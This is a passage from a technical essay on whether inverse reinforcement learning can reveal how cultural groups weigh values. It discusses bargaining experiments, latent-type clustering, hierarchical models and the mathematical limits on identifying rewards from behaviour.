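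The procedure had a clearer effect. When responders had to state in advance the lowest offer they would accept, the refusal rate was about 13 percentage points higher than when they answered an actual offer. Procedure also matters in the *trust game*, where one player sends money that the experimenter multiplies and the other decides how much to return. Johnson and Mislin, in *Cultures of Kindness*, analysed 84 runs of the game and attributed about 40% of the variance in the amounts sent to differences in experimental protocol. The weights inferred for two countries could therefore differ only because the researchers used different procedures.

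Everyday circumstances may matter as well. Henrich and colleagues ran experiments in 15 small-scale societies for *Economic man in cross-cultural perspective*. People behaved more generously in societies that relied more on markets and where people gained more from cooperating in daily life. Individuals' economic and demographic characteristics did not consistently explain their play, and in many of the societies people played much as they dealt with each other outside the game. These patterns would be expected if players follow their community's conventions. But people who gain from cooperating every day may also come to care more about others, so the correlation does not show which of the two views is right.

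### Playing by the rules of a familiar custom

A more direct test is to change how players interpret a game while keeping their culture fixed. Cronk (2007) did this with Maasai men in Kenya in *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*. The Maasai word *osotua*, literally "umbilical cord", refers to a lasting gift-giving relationship in which partners ask only for what they need, give only that much, and do not treat gifts as debts.

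In each of 50 trust games, both players started with 100 shillings, about a day's wage. The first player could give the second any part of this, Cronk tripled the gift, and the second player could then give some of their money back. The players lived in different towns and did not know who their partners were. In half of the games, Cronk's assistant added one sentence to the instructions: "This is an osotua game."

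| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First player's gift, as a share of their money | 38.0% | 30.8% |
| Return the first player expected | 89.6 shillings | 64.0 shillings |
| Second player's return, as a share of their money | 32.5% | 25.5% |

All three figures fell. A researcher who fitted weights to the two halves separately might describe one group as less generous or less trusting, even though all the men came from the same culture. Cronk argues that this description would be wrong. Without the sentence, men who gave more also expected a larger share back, as an investor would. When the sentence was included, second players returned a larger share to those who had given less, which fits a custom of responding to need. Features that include only sums of money cannot represent need.

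The evidence is moderate. The difference in first players' gifts was not significant, and the other two differences were borderline, even though Cronk used one-tailed tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction. Cronk also did not strictly randomise, because the first 25 men to arrive each day played without the sentence and the next 25 with it. But five of the first players had earlier answered Cronk's questions about osotua, and leaving them out made the effect stronger.

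Players sometimes supply such a frame themselves. Cronk cites Jean Ensminger's work with the Orma, another Kenyan people, who recognised a game about contributing to a common fund as *harambee*, the local practice of raising money for public projects. David Tracer found that players in Highland New Guinea both made and refused high offers in the ultimatum game. No plausible weight on money or equality explains refusing a generous offer, but refusing makes sense in a society where people compete by giving gifts.

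### Why responders still refuse money

People who think the groups have different values can accept much of this without changing their view. Researchers can measure expectations and put them into the model. In IRL, the chance that a responder accepts is part of the environment, so an analyst who uses each population's own acceptance rates can avoid the error in the example above. Some behaviour may then remain unexplained. In Lamalera, the average offer was 58%. A selfish proposer who is sure that this offer will be accepted, leaving them 42%, should prefer to offer an equal split unless they believe that responders would refuse it at least 16% of the time, and researchers can ask proposers whether they believe this.

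The model depends on what players believed, which may differ from what happened. Cronk's averages and correlations imply that first players received about 69 shillings without the added sentence and 46 with it, compared with the 90 and 64 they had expected. The sentence lowered expectations by about as much as it lowered returns, which supports the view that players adjust to what others will do. But both groups expected more than they received, so an analyst who used the actual returns would underestimate how profitable giving had seemed to these men, and might attribute their gifts to generosity instead.

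Responders' behaviour is harder for the expectations view to explain. Some responders turn money down even though they have nothing to predict, since they know the offer and a one-shot game ends with their reply. In the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues combined, raising the offered share by one percentage point reduced refusals as much as making the whole sum 48% larger. For someone offered 40%, the extra percentage point means only 2.5% more money, while the larger sum means 48% more. The responders' reward therefore seems to include a comparison between the two players' gains.

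Defenders of the equilibrium account answer that refusing offers is a habit from everyday life, where people deal with each other repeatedly. If so, practice with strangers should weaken it. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that experienced proposers offered less, but that experience had no significant effect on refusals for a given offer. This counts against the habit explanation, though a few rounds in a laboratory may be too few to unlearn a lifelong habit. *Norms as Equilibria*, by Lahno, surveys theories that treat social norms as a way of selecting one equilibrium among several, and argues that pure rational-choice theory seems unable to explain why norms motivate people at all.

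Refusals are therefore good evidence that people care about more than their own money, but they do not show that groups weigh the same values differently. A responder may compare an offer with what proposers usually give. An offer of 30 may be insulting where most people offer 50 but ordinary where most offer 35. Expectations would then affect the reward itself as well as the chance of earning it, and two groups that equally dislike being treated worse than usual would refuse different offers.

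## The view that types of people matter more than labelled groups

Suppose ten people from one country each choose four times between keeping eight of ten coins and splitting the coins equally. Three never split equally, two do so once, one does so twice, two do so three times, and two always do. Together they split equally in 18 of 40 choices, or 45%. A researcher can easily find weights that reproduce this figure, but those weights describe almost none of the ten people. Five of them make the same choice all four times, whereas only one or two would if everyone had a 45% chance of splitting equally each time.

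On this view, people in most labelled groups, such as nationalities, differ so much that one set of weights describes few of them, so researchers should instead infer from behaviour *latent types*, which are sets of people with similar weights.

Countries can differ because they contain different mixes of the same types. Suppose two countries contain the same two types, one that splits equally 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time. If the second type makes up 30% of country A and 50% of country B, people split equally 38% of the time in A and 50% in B. A researcher who fits one set of weights per country will find two different sets, although neither describes anyone in either country. With equally large samples, nationality explains only about 4% of the variance in how often people split equally, while type explains all of it.

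Some evidence supports such variety. Gal and colleagues needed two types to describe just 32 players of Colored Trails. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, point out that moral standards differ between families and individuals within one society, as well as between societies.

### Sorting people while fitting their weights

A researcher who knew everyone's type could run IRL on each type separately. One who knew each type's weights could work out who belonged to it. Usually the researcher knows neither. In 2011, Monica Babeş-Vroman and colleagues applied *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a standard statistical method for circular problems of this kind, to IRL. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, describe the procedure, which comes down to four steps:

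1. Guess each type's weights and its share of the population.
2. Compute the probability that each demonstrator belongs to each type.
3. Refit each type's weights to all the demonstrations, counting each one in proportion to its probability of belonging to that type. Set the type's share to its average probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 2 uses Bayes' rule. If type $k$ has weights $\theta_k$ and share $\rho_k$, the probability that demonstrator $i$, with choices $\tau_i$, belongs to it is

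$$u_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k\, P(\tau_i \mid \theta_k)}{\sum_{k'} \rho_{k'}\, P(\tau_i \mid \theta_{k'})}$$

For the ten people, start by guessing that there are two equally common types, both with a choice consistency of 1. The first puts a weight of 0.73 on its own coins and 0.27 on the other player's, so it chooses the equal split with probability 0.2. The second has these weights reversed and chooses it with probability 0.8. Someone who splits equally in three trials out of four makes choices that have probability $0.2^3 \times 0.8 = 0.0064$ under the first type and $0.8^3 \times 0.2 = 0.1024$ under the second. The probability that this person belongs to the second type is therefore

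$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1024}{0.5 \times 0.1024 + 0.5 \times 0.0064} \approx 0.94$$

The same calculation gives 0.996 for someone who always splits equally, 0.5 for someone who does so twice, 0.06 for someone who does so once and 0.004 for someone who never does.

In step 3, the person with three equal splits counts 94% towards the second type and 6% towards the first. Adding up all ten people gives the second type 14.7 equal splits in 18.0 choices, a rate of 0.82, and the first type 3.3 in 22.0, a rate of 0.15. This moves the two types' weights further apart. The first type now weights its own coins 0.58 more than the other player's, up from 0.46, and the second type weights its own coins 0.50 less than the other player's. The second type's share drops to 45%, and the next round starts from these numbers.

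Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, show that when the reward model is maximum entropy IRL, step 3 matches average features as usual, but weights the averages by these probabilities. They also point out that people lose concentration and may not pursue one reward consistently, so two demonstrations by the same person can end up in different clusters. A researcher who wants to find types of people therefore has to keep each person's choices together, as in the example, because otherwise the clusters may be types of occasion.

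### Stopping at the wrong types

A round of EM never makes the demonstrations less probable, but the procedure can stop at a poor answer. In the simplest case, the first guess gives two equally common types identical weights. Everyone then belongs to each type with probability 0.5, the refitted weights are again identical, and the algorithm never separates the types.

A common remedy is to try many random starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. But Snoswell and colleagues found that a mixture can have a high likelihood, and so predict behaviour well, even though it describes the wrong types. They simulated agents crossing a small grid, each of which preferred one of three kinds of terrain. On new paths, EM from a random start had an average negative log-likelihood of 20.05, against 19.65 from a better start. Lower is better, but the margins of error overlapped. The random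 start was much worse at sorting the paths by type, with an error of 0.13 against 0.03, where 0 is perfect. Agents that followed its learned rewards also lost more of the true reward, 6.75 units against 3.70.

The better start, called a warm start, adds up the features along each path, groups paths with similar totals, and then fits reward weights to each group separately. EM begins from those weights. In the simulation, EM took an average of 3.4 rounds to converge from a warm start, compared with 17.2 from a random start.

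Snoswell and colleagues also prove that a version of the warm start is "near-optimal" if the types' features are well separated. Here "near-optimal" means that EM is close to stopping, because the next round will hardly change the probabilities of belonging to each type. The guarantee doesn't cover how close the weights are to the true ones. Even for widely separated types, the bound can't fall below a level that depends on how many paths are atypical or in the wrong cluster.

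Their one experiment with human behaviour used GPS records of taxis in Porto, Portugal. A preliminary analysis suggested three types. The warm start cut the average fitting time from 198 minutes to 68, but the resulting models predicted new trips no better than models fitted from random starts. Between 85% and 90% of the demonstrations showed a preference for roads with higher speed limits, while the rest differed in the districts and kinds of road they favoured.

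This is weak evidence for types of people. The experiment compared ways of starting EM and did not test whether three types predict trips better than one. It also sorted trips, not drivers. Snoswell and colleagues note that a passenger may ask for the cheapest route or the fastest, so one driver could produce both kinds of trip.

### How many types, if any

Adding types never worsens the best fit to the original data, and with ten types each of the ten people could have their own. Researchers therefore need a reason to stop. One option is the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which penalises each additional number that the model has to estimate:

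$$\text{BIC} = -2\log L + d \log n$$

$L$ is the probability of the data under the fitted model, $d$ is the number of estimated quantities and $n$ is the number of people. A lower BIC is better. For the ten people, the model with one type has a BIC of 57.4. The model with two types has a BIC of 52.8 after the single round of EM above, so it is better by this criterion.

Another option is to let the number grow with the data. A *Dirichlet process* is a prior distribution over groupings that sets no limit on how many groups there are. The *Chinese restaurant process* describes the same idea as a sequence of diners choosing tables. If $n$ people already have types, the next person joins an existing type with probability proportional to its membership, and starts a new one with probability

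$$\frac{\alpha}{n + \alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and ten people already assigned to types, a newcomer starts a new type with probability 1/11 before the researcher has seen any of their choices. The algorithm then updates this probability according to how well each type explains those choices. Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim brought this approach to IRL in 2012.

Rajasekaran and colleagues combined it with EM. To save computation, their algorithm takes only one small step towards the best weights in each round and uses random resampling to remove types with hardly any members. They proved that it still converges, though only to a local optimum, and tested it on a grid world and simulated robot cars. The researcher still has to choose $\alpha$, and a larger value tends to produce more types.

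Neither approach shows that distinct types exist. If there were no types and people's rates of equal splitting were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a sample of ten would contain, on average, two people at each score from zero to four. The actual numbers were 3, 2, 1, 2 and 2, which are almost as probable under this even spread as under the two fitted types. Separate clusters can also appear because the researcher left out a feature. Rajasekaran and colleagues suggest that adding the missing feature might explain all the demonstrations better. For instance, if some of the ten had been told that the other player was poor, people with the same weights could have behaved differently and been mistaken for two types.

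In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) treat the number of types as a compromise between detail and brevity. They assume, like the earlier work on grounding, that everyone agrees on how far each action promotes each value. Agents compare pairs of action sequences, both overall and on each value separately. The algorithm assigns each agent to the cluster whose weights best match that agent's overall preferences, then updates the weights and the shared grounding. It also collects comparisons of new sequences, which it generates from the behaviour it has learned so far.

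Two measures determine the compromise. *Representativeness* is the average share of comparisons on which an agent agrees with its cluster. *Conciseness* is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree. The algorithm tries to minimise

$$\frac{1 - \text{representativeness}}{1 + \text{conciseness}}$$

so a new cluster has to match its members better without nearly duplicating an existing one.

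All the agents in the experiments were simulated. In a firefighting task, 15 agents shared five sets of true weights. The algorithm found four clusters in eight runs out of ten and five in the other two, and it matched 96.8% of the comparisons it had not trained on. An earlier method, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapted to produce clusters, matched 92.2%. In a driving task, 28 agents shared fourteen sets of true weights. The algorithm grouped them into four to six clusters and still matched 90.8% of new comparisons, compared with 89.0% for the earlier method.

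The driving result shows that the number of clusters is a poor guide to the number of value systems in a society, since five clusters can usefully summarise fourteen kinds of agent. Some clusters also had different preferences but led to the same behaviour, much like the agents in the Shanghai route-choice task. The new comparisons came from the same agents as the training data, so they do not test how well the clusters would describe other agents.

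### Individual weights around a group average

If people vary smoothly, a *hierarchical model* is a more natural description. It gives every person their own weights, but treats them as draws from a distribution around a group average:

$$w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_g, \Sigma_g)$$

$w_i$ are the weights of person $i$, $\mu_g$ is the average for group $g$, and $\Sigma_g$ describes how widely the members' weights vary. The researcher estimates all of these together. The estimated weights for someone with few recorded choices are close to the group average, while those for someone with many mostly reflect their own behaviour.

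The same principle is easier to follow with rates of equal splitting. Suppose the group average is 45%, and people vary enough that this average is worth as much as four choices by the person in question. The best estimate for someone who splits equally in three trials out of four is

$$\frac{3 + 4 \times 0.45}{4 + 4} = 0.60$$

The predicted probability of an equal split rises to 0.72 after 30 equal splits in 40 trials, and is 0.45 with no trials. The initial two-type model makes a different prediction for the person with three equal splits. It assigns them to the second type with probability 0.94, which gives a probability of 0.76 for another equal split. A researcher could compare the two models by observing more choices from the same people.

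A hierarchical model also estimates how much labels matter, by comparing the differences between group averages with the variation among members of each group. Labels matter more when the differences between groups are large relative to the variation within them. Fitting one set of weights per group assumes that labels matter, because it sets the variation within groups to zero.

In 2011, Christos Dimitrakakis and Constantin Rothkopf proposed a Bayesian method for solving several related IRL problems. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, says the method represents differences between reward functions through a joint prior over rewards and policies.

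Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use hierarchical inference to explain how children learn morality. In their model, a "moral theory" is a set of weights on abstract principles for valuing other people's welfare, such as giving special consideration to relatives or members of one's own group. Children see only a few decisions by a few adults, but they can infer the weights behind those decisions and use them to form expectations about people they have never met. They can also learn more from each situation by pooling evidence across different ones.

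The model also suggests why groups have an average and why people depart from it. Children adopt the values of people they care about, which tends to spread and average weights across a society. They also adjust their principles to fit their attachments, so someone who befriends one outsider may come to value all outsiders more. If this is right, members of a group should resemble each other without being identical, which is what a hierarchical model assumes. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated these dynamics, so their results illustrate the idea but do not measure how widely real groups vary.

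### Different aims or different consistency

People with the same aims can also differ in how reliably they pursue them. An ordinary mixture model that assumes everyone chooses equally consistently may split such people into separate types with different weights. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, avoid this by estimating reward types and consistency types together. Their model has $K$ rewards and $H$ temperatures, where a higher temperature means less consistent choices, and each demonstration comes from one combination of reward and temperature. With two of each, there are four combinations, but the model estimates only two sets of weights.

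Doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves behaviour unchanged, so Zhu and colleagues fix the overall size of every reward. They also require the average reward across the actions in each state to be zero. They then prove that, if the environment is known and every state can be reached from every other, the distribution of sufficiently long demonstrations determines the rewards, the temperatures, how many there are of each, and how common each combination is. A sufficient length is

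$$T \geq 2KH|S| - 1$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. For two rewards and two temperatures, this means 7 choices per person if everyone faces the same options every time, and 639 on a grid of 80 squares. These lengths are enough in principle, with unlimited demonstrators, though shorter demonstrations may also suffice.

A second result is that an ordinary mixture with the same number of components cannot reproduce a population with several temperatures, given demonstrations of this length. This does not prove that preferences and consistency are separate, because the result depends on the fixed size of the rewards. If the ordinary mixture could double one type's weights, it could imitate a person with the same aims and half the temperature. The model can therefore separate people with different priorities from people who differ only in consistency, but it treats caring twice as much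 about everything as greater consistency.

In simulations with 300 demonstrations of 1,000 actions each, BIC picked the correct numbers of rewards and temperatures in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on the setting. The model predicted new demonstrations better than an ordinary mixture, but the typical gain in log-likelihood was only 0.0006 to 0.0022 per action. When demonstrations had only ten actions each, adding more demonstrators improved the estimated rewards but hardly improved the assignment of individuals to types.

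The only real demonstrators were 79 white storks, whose autumn movements gave 140 yearly tracks. The model with four rewards and three temperatures had the best BIC, 179 points better than the best model with a single temperature. But four rewards beat three by less than 2 points, so the number of distinct aims is much less certain than the finding that consistency varied. The result doesn't show whether the same is true of people.

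### Predicting new students

Islam provides the most direct evidence from real people that types help with prediction. Undergraduates used a computer tutor to learn probability. Before each problem, they chose to solve it alone, solve it with the tutor, or read a worked solution. They were all in the same year and studying the same subject, so they already shared a fairly narrow label. Islam compared a method that learns one policy for everyone with an EM version that learns a separate policy for each type.

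In the main test, the EM version correctly predicted 79.5% of choices by students outside the training data, compared with 73.7% for the single policy. In a harder test, Islam trained both methods on 24 students from spring 2021 and tested them on 29 from spring 2022. The EM version predicted 74.5% of choices correctly and the single policy 66.9%. Islam also tried both methods on clinical records from three sources about preventing septic shock. For each test, the table gives two scores, both with a maximum of 1. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and AUC measures how well a model ranks the options, with 0.5 meaning chance.

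| Data | F1, one policy | F1, several types | AUC, one policy | AUC, several types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, cross-validation | 0.705 | 0.769 | 0.836 | 0.877 |
| Students, following year | 0.656 | 0.740 | 0.789 | 0.871 |
| Clinical records, MIMIC-III | 0.634 | 0.778 | 0.635 | 0.779 |
| Clinical records, CCHS | 0.631 | 0.607 | 0.553 | 0.605 |
| Clinical records, Mayo Clinic | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.640 | 0.597 |

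Types helped on both measures for the students and for the largest clinical dataset, but on only one measure for each of the other datasets. Islam attributes the mixed results to those datasets being smaller, which left less variety for the types to capture.

The student result is encouraging, but it comes from a selected group. Islam kept only 53 of the original 128 students, those whose test scores had improved or remained high. The five types found in the 2021 data had between two and nine members each. The 2022 students fell into the same types in similar proportions, but with so few people, the comparison could have detected only a very large change.

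The comparison may also favour the types. Islam sorted the 2022 students into the types learned from 2021, which requires observing some of their behaviour. If the predictions relied on this sorting, the EM version used information about each new student that the single policy did not. The method produces a policy for each type rather than weights on values, so it can show that students choose differently but not what they care about. The study cannot compare types with labelled groups because Islam collected no demographic data.

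### What labels are still good for

Even if types explain more of the variation between people, labels are useful because a researcher knows them before seeing any behaviour. In the example of two countries with the same two types, the best prediction is a 38% chance of an equal split for a newcomer from country A and a 50% chance for one from country B. Knowing that both types exist does not improve either prediction until the researcher has seen the newcomer make a choice.

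The label matters less after a few choices. Suppose each newcomer splits equally in three of four trials. The chance of another equal split is now 72% for the newcomer from A and 76% for the newcomer from B. The gap between the two predictions has shrunk from 12 percentage points to 4, and further choices would shrink it more.

Labels are therefore most useful when there is little data on each person. Many bargaining experiments record only one decision per player, which may make types impossible to recover. If everyone chooses once between the same two options, a single type fits exactly as well as any mixture with the same average. The problem can persist with longer records, as it does with the ten-action demonstrations in Zhu and colleagues' simulations. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their clustering method needs more data for new agents than some methods for personalising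 chatbots.

Labels such as age can also help to identify types. In the stork data, the birds most associated with flying southwest had an average age of 0.17 years, while those most associated with staying in the north averaged 2.40 years. Each additional year of age raised the estimated probability of belonging to the northern type by about 11 percentage points. A model of people could likewise let the share of each type differ between countries, then update its prediction for each person as they make choices.

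## When behaviour determines the weights

People who think that groups value things differently tend to treat fitted weights as facts about a group, while those who stress circumstances answer that other weights would have fitted equally well. This is partly a mathematical question of whether the weights are *identified*, meaning that unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible value for each. If a weight is not identified, recruiting more people will not determine it, and a difference between two groups' fitted weights may come from the fitting procedure.

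### Weights and consistency

Suppose members of group P put a weight of 0.7 on their own gain and 0.3 on another player's gain, with a choice consistency of 0.5. Group Q's weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and its choice consistency is 1. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the chooser's coins first.

| Group | Weights | Consistency | Chooses (5, 5) over (8, 2) | Chooses (7, 5) over (8, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
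| P | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.525 |
| Q | 0.6, 0.4 | 1 | 0.354 | 0.646 |

The choice between (5, 5) and (8, 2) does not distinguish the groups. P loses more reward by splitting equally, but also chooses less reliably, and the two differences cancel out. The second choice separates them. Under the logistic rule, the logarithm of the odds of choosing an option equals $\beta$ times its advantage in reward, so the two choices give two equations:

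$$\beta(3w_2 - 3w_1) = \ln\frac{0.354}{0.646} = -0.6$$

$$\beta(3w_2 - w_1) = 0.1 \text{ for P}, \quad 0.6 \text{ for Q}$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives $2\beta w_1$, which is 0.7 for P and 1.2 for Q. So $\beta w_1$ is 0.35 for P and 0.6 for Q, and $\beta w_2$ is 0.15 for P and 0.4 for Q.

The equations contain only the products of $\beta$ and the weights, so observing more choices would not separate $\beta$ from the weights. For example, P would behave exactly the same with weights of 7 and 3 and a consistency $\beta$ of 0.05. But the data do determine the ratio of the weights, because $\beta$ cancels out of it. This ratio is the exchange rate between a player's own coins and the other player's, and it is 2.33 for P and 1.5 for Q.

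Researchers should therefore compare groups on ratios. Someone who sets $\beta$ to 1 for both groups will report weights of 0.35 and 0.15 for P, and 0.6 and 0.4 for Q. Q then seems to care more about its own money, although Q is more willing to give money up. Comparing consistency is no safer. If the weights must add up to one, Q is twice as consistent as P. If the weight on own gain must equal one, Q is only 1.7 times as consistent. (Zhu and colleagues' mixture of rewards and temperatures needs a similar convention.)

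A second choice between (6, 4) and (8, 2) would not have helped, because it also trades own coins for the other player's one for one and so repeats the first equation. Choices between splits of a fixed sum reveal only $\beta(w_1 - w_2)$, however many there are. With $k$ features, a researcher needs at least $k$ choices whose feature differences are not combinations of each other. Responders in an ultimatum game provide such choices, because refusing leaves both players with nothing. Accepting 2 of 10 coins gives the responder 2 and the other player 8, while accepting 5 gives each player 5.

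Identification also assumes unlimited data. With 100 choices per group on each menu, the gap between 0.525 and 0.646 is less than two standard errors. The estimate of $\beta w_2$ for P would be 0.15, give or take about 0.11, so P's ratio could be almost anything above 1.

### Moving reward between today and tomorrow

Tasks with several steps add another ambiguity. Suppose a person can spend one coin to help a neighbour, who returns a favour worth two coins the next day. The person has a discount factor of 0.9 and a choice consistency of 1, and the features are coins and the act of helping. The advantage of helping is

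$$-w_{\text{coins}} + w_{\text{help}} + 0.9 \times 2\,w_{\text{coins}} = 0.8\,w_{\text{coins}} + w_{\text{help}}$$

Someone with a weight of 1 on coins and 0 on helping gets an advantage of 0.8 and helps 69% of the time, as does someone with a weight of 0 on coins and 0.8 on helping. The first person wants the favour and the second likes to help, but no amount of data from this neighbourhood would tell them apart. If a stranger who is leaving town needs help, no favour will follow, so the first person helps only 27% of the time, while the second still helps 69% of the time.

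This is an example of *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. Each step adds the discounted potential of the next state, and the next step subtracts it again. Over a whole sequence, everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the starting state. Since this is the same for every policy, the best behaviour stays the same. In the example, $\Phi$ is 2 when the person is owed a favour and 0 otherwise. This raises the reward for helping from −1 to 0.8 and lowers the reward for the favour from 2 to 0.

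Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much freedom this leaves. In the version of their theorem that Rolland and colleagues give, the researcher knows a person's exact policy $\pi$, in which every action has some chance. The researcher can then choose any function $v$ for how good each state is, and exactly one reward fits both:

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

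Each state therefore has one free number. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves, the reward has 400 entries, and perfect knowledge of the behaviour leaves 100 of them free. In a one-step choice, the free number only adds the same constant to every option, which does not change how the options compare.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) allowed the reward to depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. They proved that logistic behaviour then leaves the reward undetermined in one more way. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. A reward of 10 for the first outcome and 0 for the second produces the same behaviour as a reward of 5 for both. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely, the action is worth 9 under one reward and 5 under the other.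 They conclude that the data and its planned use have to be judged together, because an ambiguity that is harmless when imitating someone can make predictions of their behaviour elsewhere wrong.

Asking whether the remaining rewards are equivalent for a given use produces only a yes or a no. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose measuring how bad the ambiguity is. They collect every reward compatible with the data into a *feasible set*, then choose the answer whose worst error over that set is smallest:

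$$x^* \in \arg\min_{x} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathcal{L}(r, x)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the feasible set and $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ is the loss from giving answer $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. If neither weight can be negative, the data on neighbours are compatible with any advantage between −1 and 0.8 for helping the stranger. The safest estimate is the midpoint, −0.1, which is wrong by at most 0.9. That is a poor estimate, but the researcher knows how large the error could be, which would not be clear from a program that returned one arbitrary reward from the set. A study of two countries could report the range of weights compatible with each country's behaviour, and claim a difference only if the ranges do not overlap.

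### One reward in two environments

A second environment can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the researcher also observes the same people with strangers, where the advantage of helping is $-w_{\text{coins}} + w_{\text{help}}$. If people help strangers 27% of the time, this advantage equals −1. Subtracting it from the 0.8 observed with neighbours gives $1.8\,w_{\text{coins}} = 1.8$, so the weight on coins is 1 and the weight on helping is 0. If they help strangers 69% of the time, the weight on coins is 0 and the weight on helping is 0.8.

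Cao and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. Take two people, whom the literature calls experts, with the same reward in environments with different transition probabilities or discount factors. The reward is determined up to a constant if the environments are "value-distinguishing". This means that the equation

$$v^1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T^1(s' \mid s,a)\,v^1(s') = v^2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T^2(s' \mid s,a)\,v^2(s')$$

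can hold for all states and actions only if $v^1$ or $v^2$ is constant. In words, a change to the reward that shaping could hide in one environment must show up in the other.

This condition is hard to check directly, so Rolland and colleagues turned it into a calculation. Let $T_a^i$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

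$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

The two environments each have one unknown value per state, which makes $2|S|$ unknowns. The rank is the number of independent constraints the two policies impose on them. One unknown always remains, because adding the same amount to every reward changes nobody's behaviour.

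The condition often holds in simple simulations. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. The condition also held on a grid of 100 squares when a random move replaced the intended one 40% of the time for one expert and 20% of the time for the other.

The experts can even share an environment if they discount the future differently. A person who cares little about tomorrow has little reason to help for the sake of a favour, but a person who enjoys helping still does. The condition is then

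$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} T_{a_1} - T_{a_2} \\ \vdots \\ T_{a_1} - T_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = |S| - 1$$

so the actions must differ enough in where they lead. The researcher must also know both discount factors, which is a lot to ask in a study of people.

Some rewards cannot be inferred from behaviour, however many experts are observed. For example, people cannot influence the weather, so a reward for sunshine has no effect on what they do. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward can never be identified when one part of the situation changes independently of people's actions and of everything else. Many conditions in bargaining experiments are like this, including the stakes and the partner's nationality.

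A short list of features can restore identification. Rolland and colleagues simulated business investment with 400 states, using random productivity as the uncontrollable part. Two experts gave a rank of 552, far below the required 799. But the true reward was a weighted sum of only three features: sales, existing capital and new investment. With this list, the combined matrix reached its full rank of 803, and the method recovered the three weights exactly. Most studies of groups also use a few features, but the theorem assumes that the list is complete.

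### The experts must want the same thing

In all of these theorems, the experts share one reward. Studies of groups usually test whether the groups share a reward, so a researcher who treats an American and a Japanese sample as the two experts assumes what the study is meant to test.

In one hypothetical town, people deal only with neighbours and care only about coins, so they help 69% of the time. In another, people meet only passing strangers and put a weight of 0.8 on helping, so they also help 69% of the time. A researcher who assumes that both towns share a reward gets $1.8\,w_{\text{coins}} = 0$ and concludes that everyone likes to help and gives coins no weight. The equations have an exact solution, so the data don't reveal the mistake. Larger tasks with more than two actions give more equations than unknowns, and a contradiction between the equations could reveal that the towns differ.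 But the contradiction might also come from a wrong discount factor or from people who misjudge their environment.

The theorems are safer to use within a group. Rolland and colleagues point out that the two experts can be one person whose environment changes while their reward stays the same. A study of two countries could therefore put people from each country in at least two environments, recover each country's weights separately, and then compare them, but most bargaining studies do not do this.

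### When a recovered reward works elsewhere

Predicting people in a new environment requires less than full identification. If every reward in the feasible set leads to the same behaviour there, any of them will do, just as the wrong weights for the Shanghai drivers still produced the right routes. Rolland and colleagues call this *generalisation* and show that it holds exactly when observing a third expert in the new environment would narrow down the reward no further. In symbols, if $M_{12}$ is the matrix for the two observed environments and $M_{123}$ is the matrix with the new one added, the condition is

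$$\text{rank}(M_{12}) = \text{rank}(M_{123}) - |S|$$

In a simulation of walking on a windy grid, no number of experts could identify the reward, because they could not control the wind. But the reward recovered from four experts, who faced different wind patterns, also gave the best behaviour under other wind patterns, and a fifth expert would have added nothing. The investment model also met the condition for a third environment with far larger productivity shocks (0.6, compared with 0.02 and 0.04).

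These results assume that the researcher knows each expert's exact policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), shows that with a limited sample of behaviour, the rank condition cannot guarantee transfer. Rank counts independent constraints, but two constraints can be independent and still be almost the same. Suppose the second environment in the helping example is a town where neighbours return favours 95% of the time instead of always. There, the person who wants the favour helps 67% of the time, and the person who likes to help does so 69% of the time. In principle this is enough to tell them apart, but the researcher would need more than 2,000 choices for the difference to exceed two standard errors.

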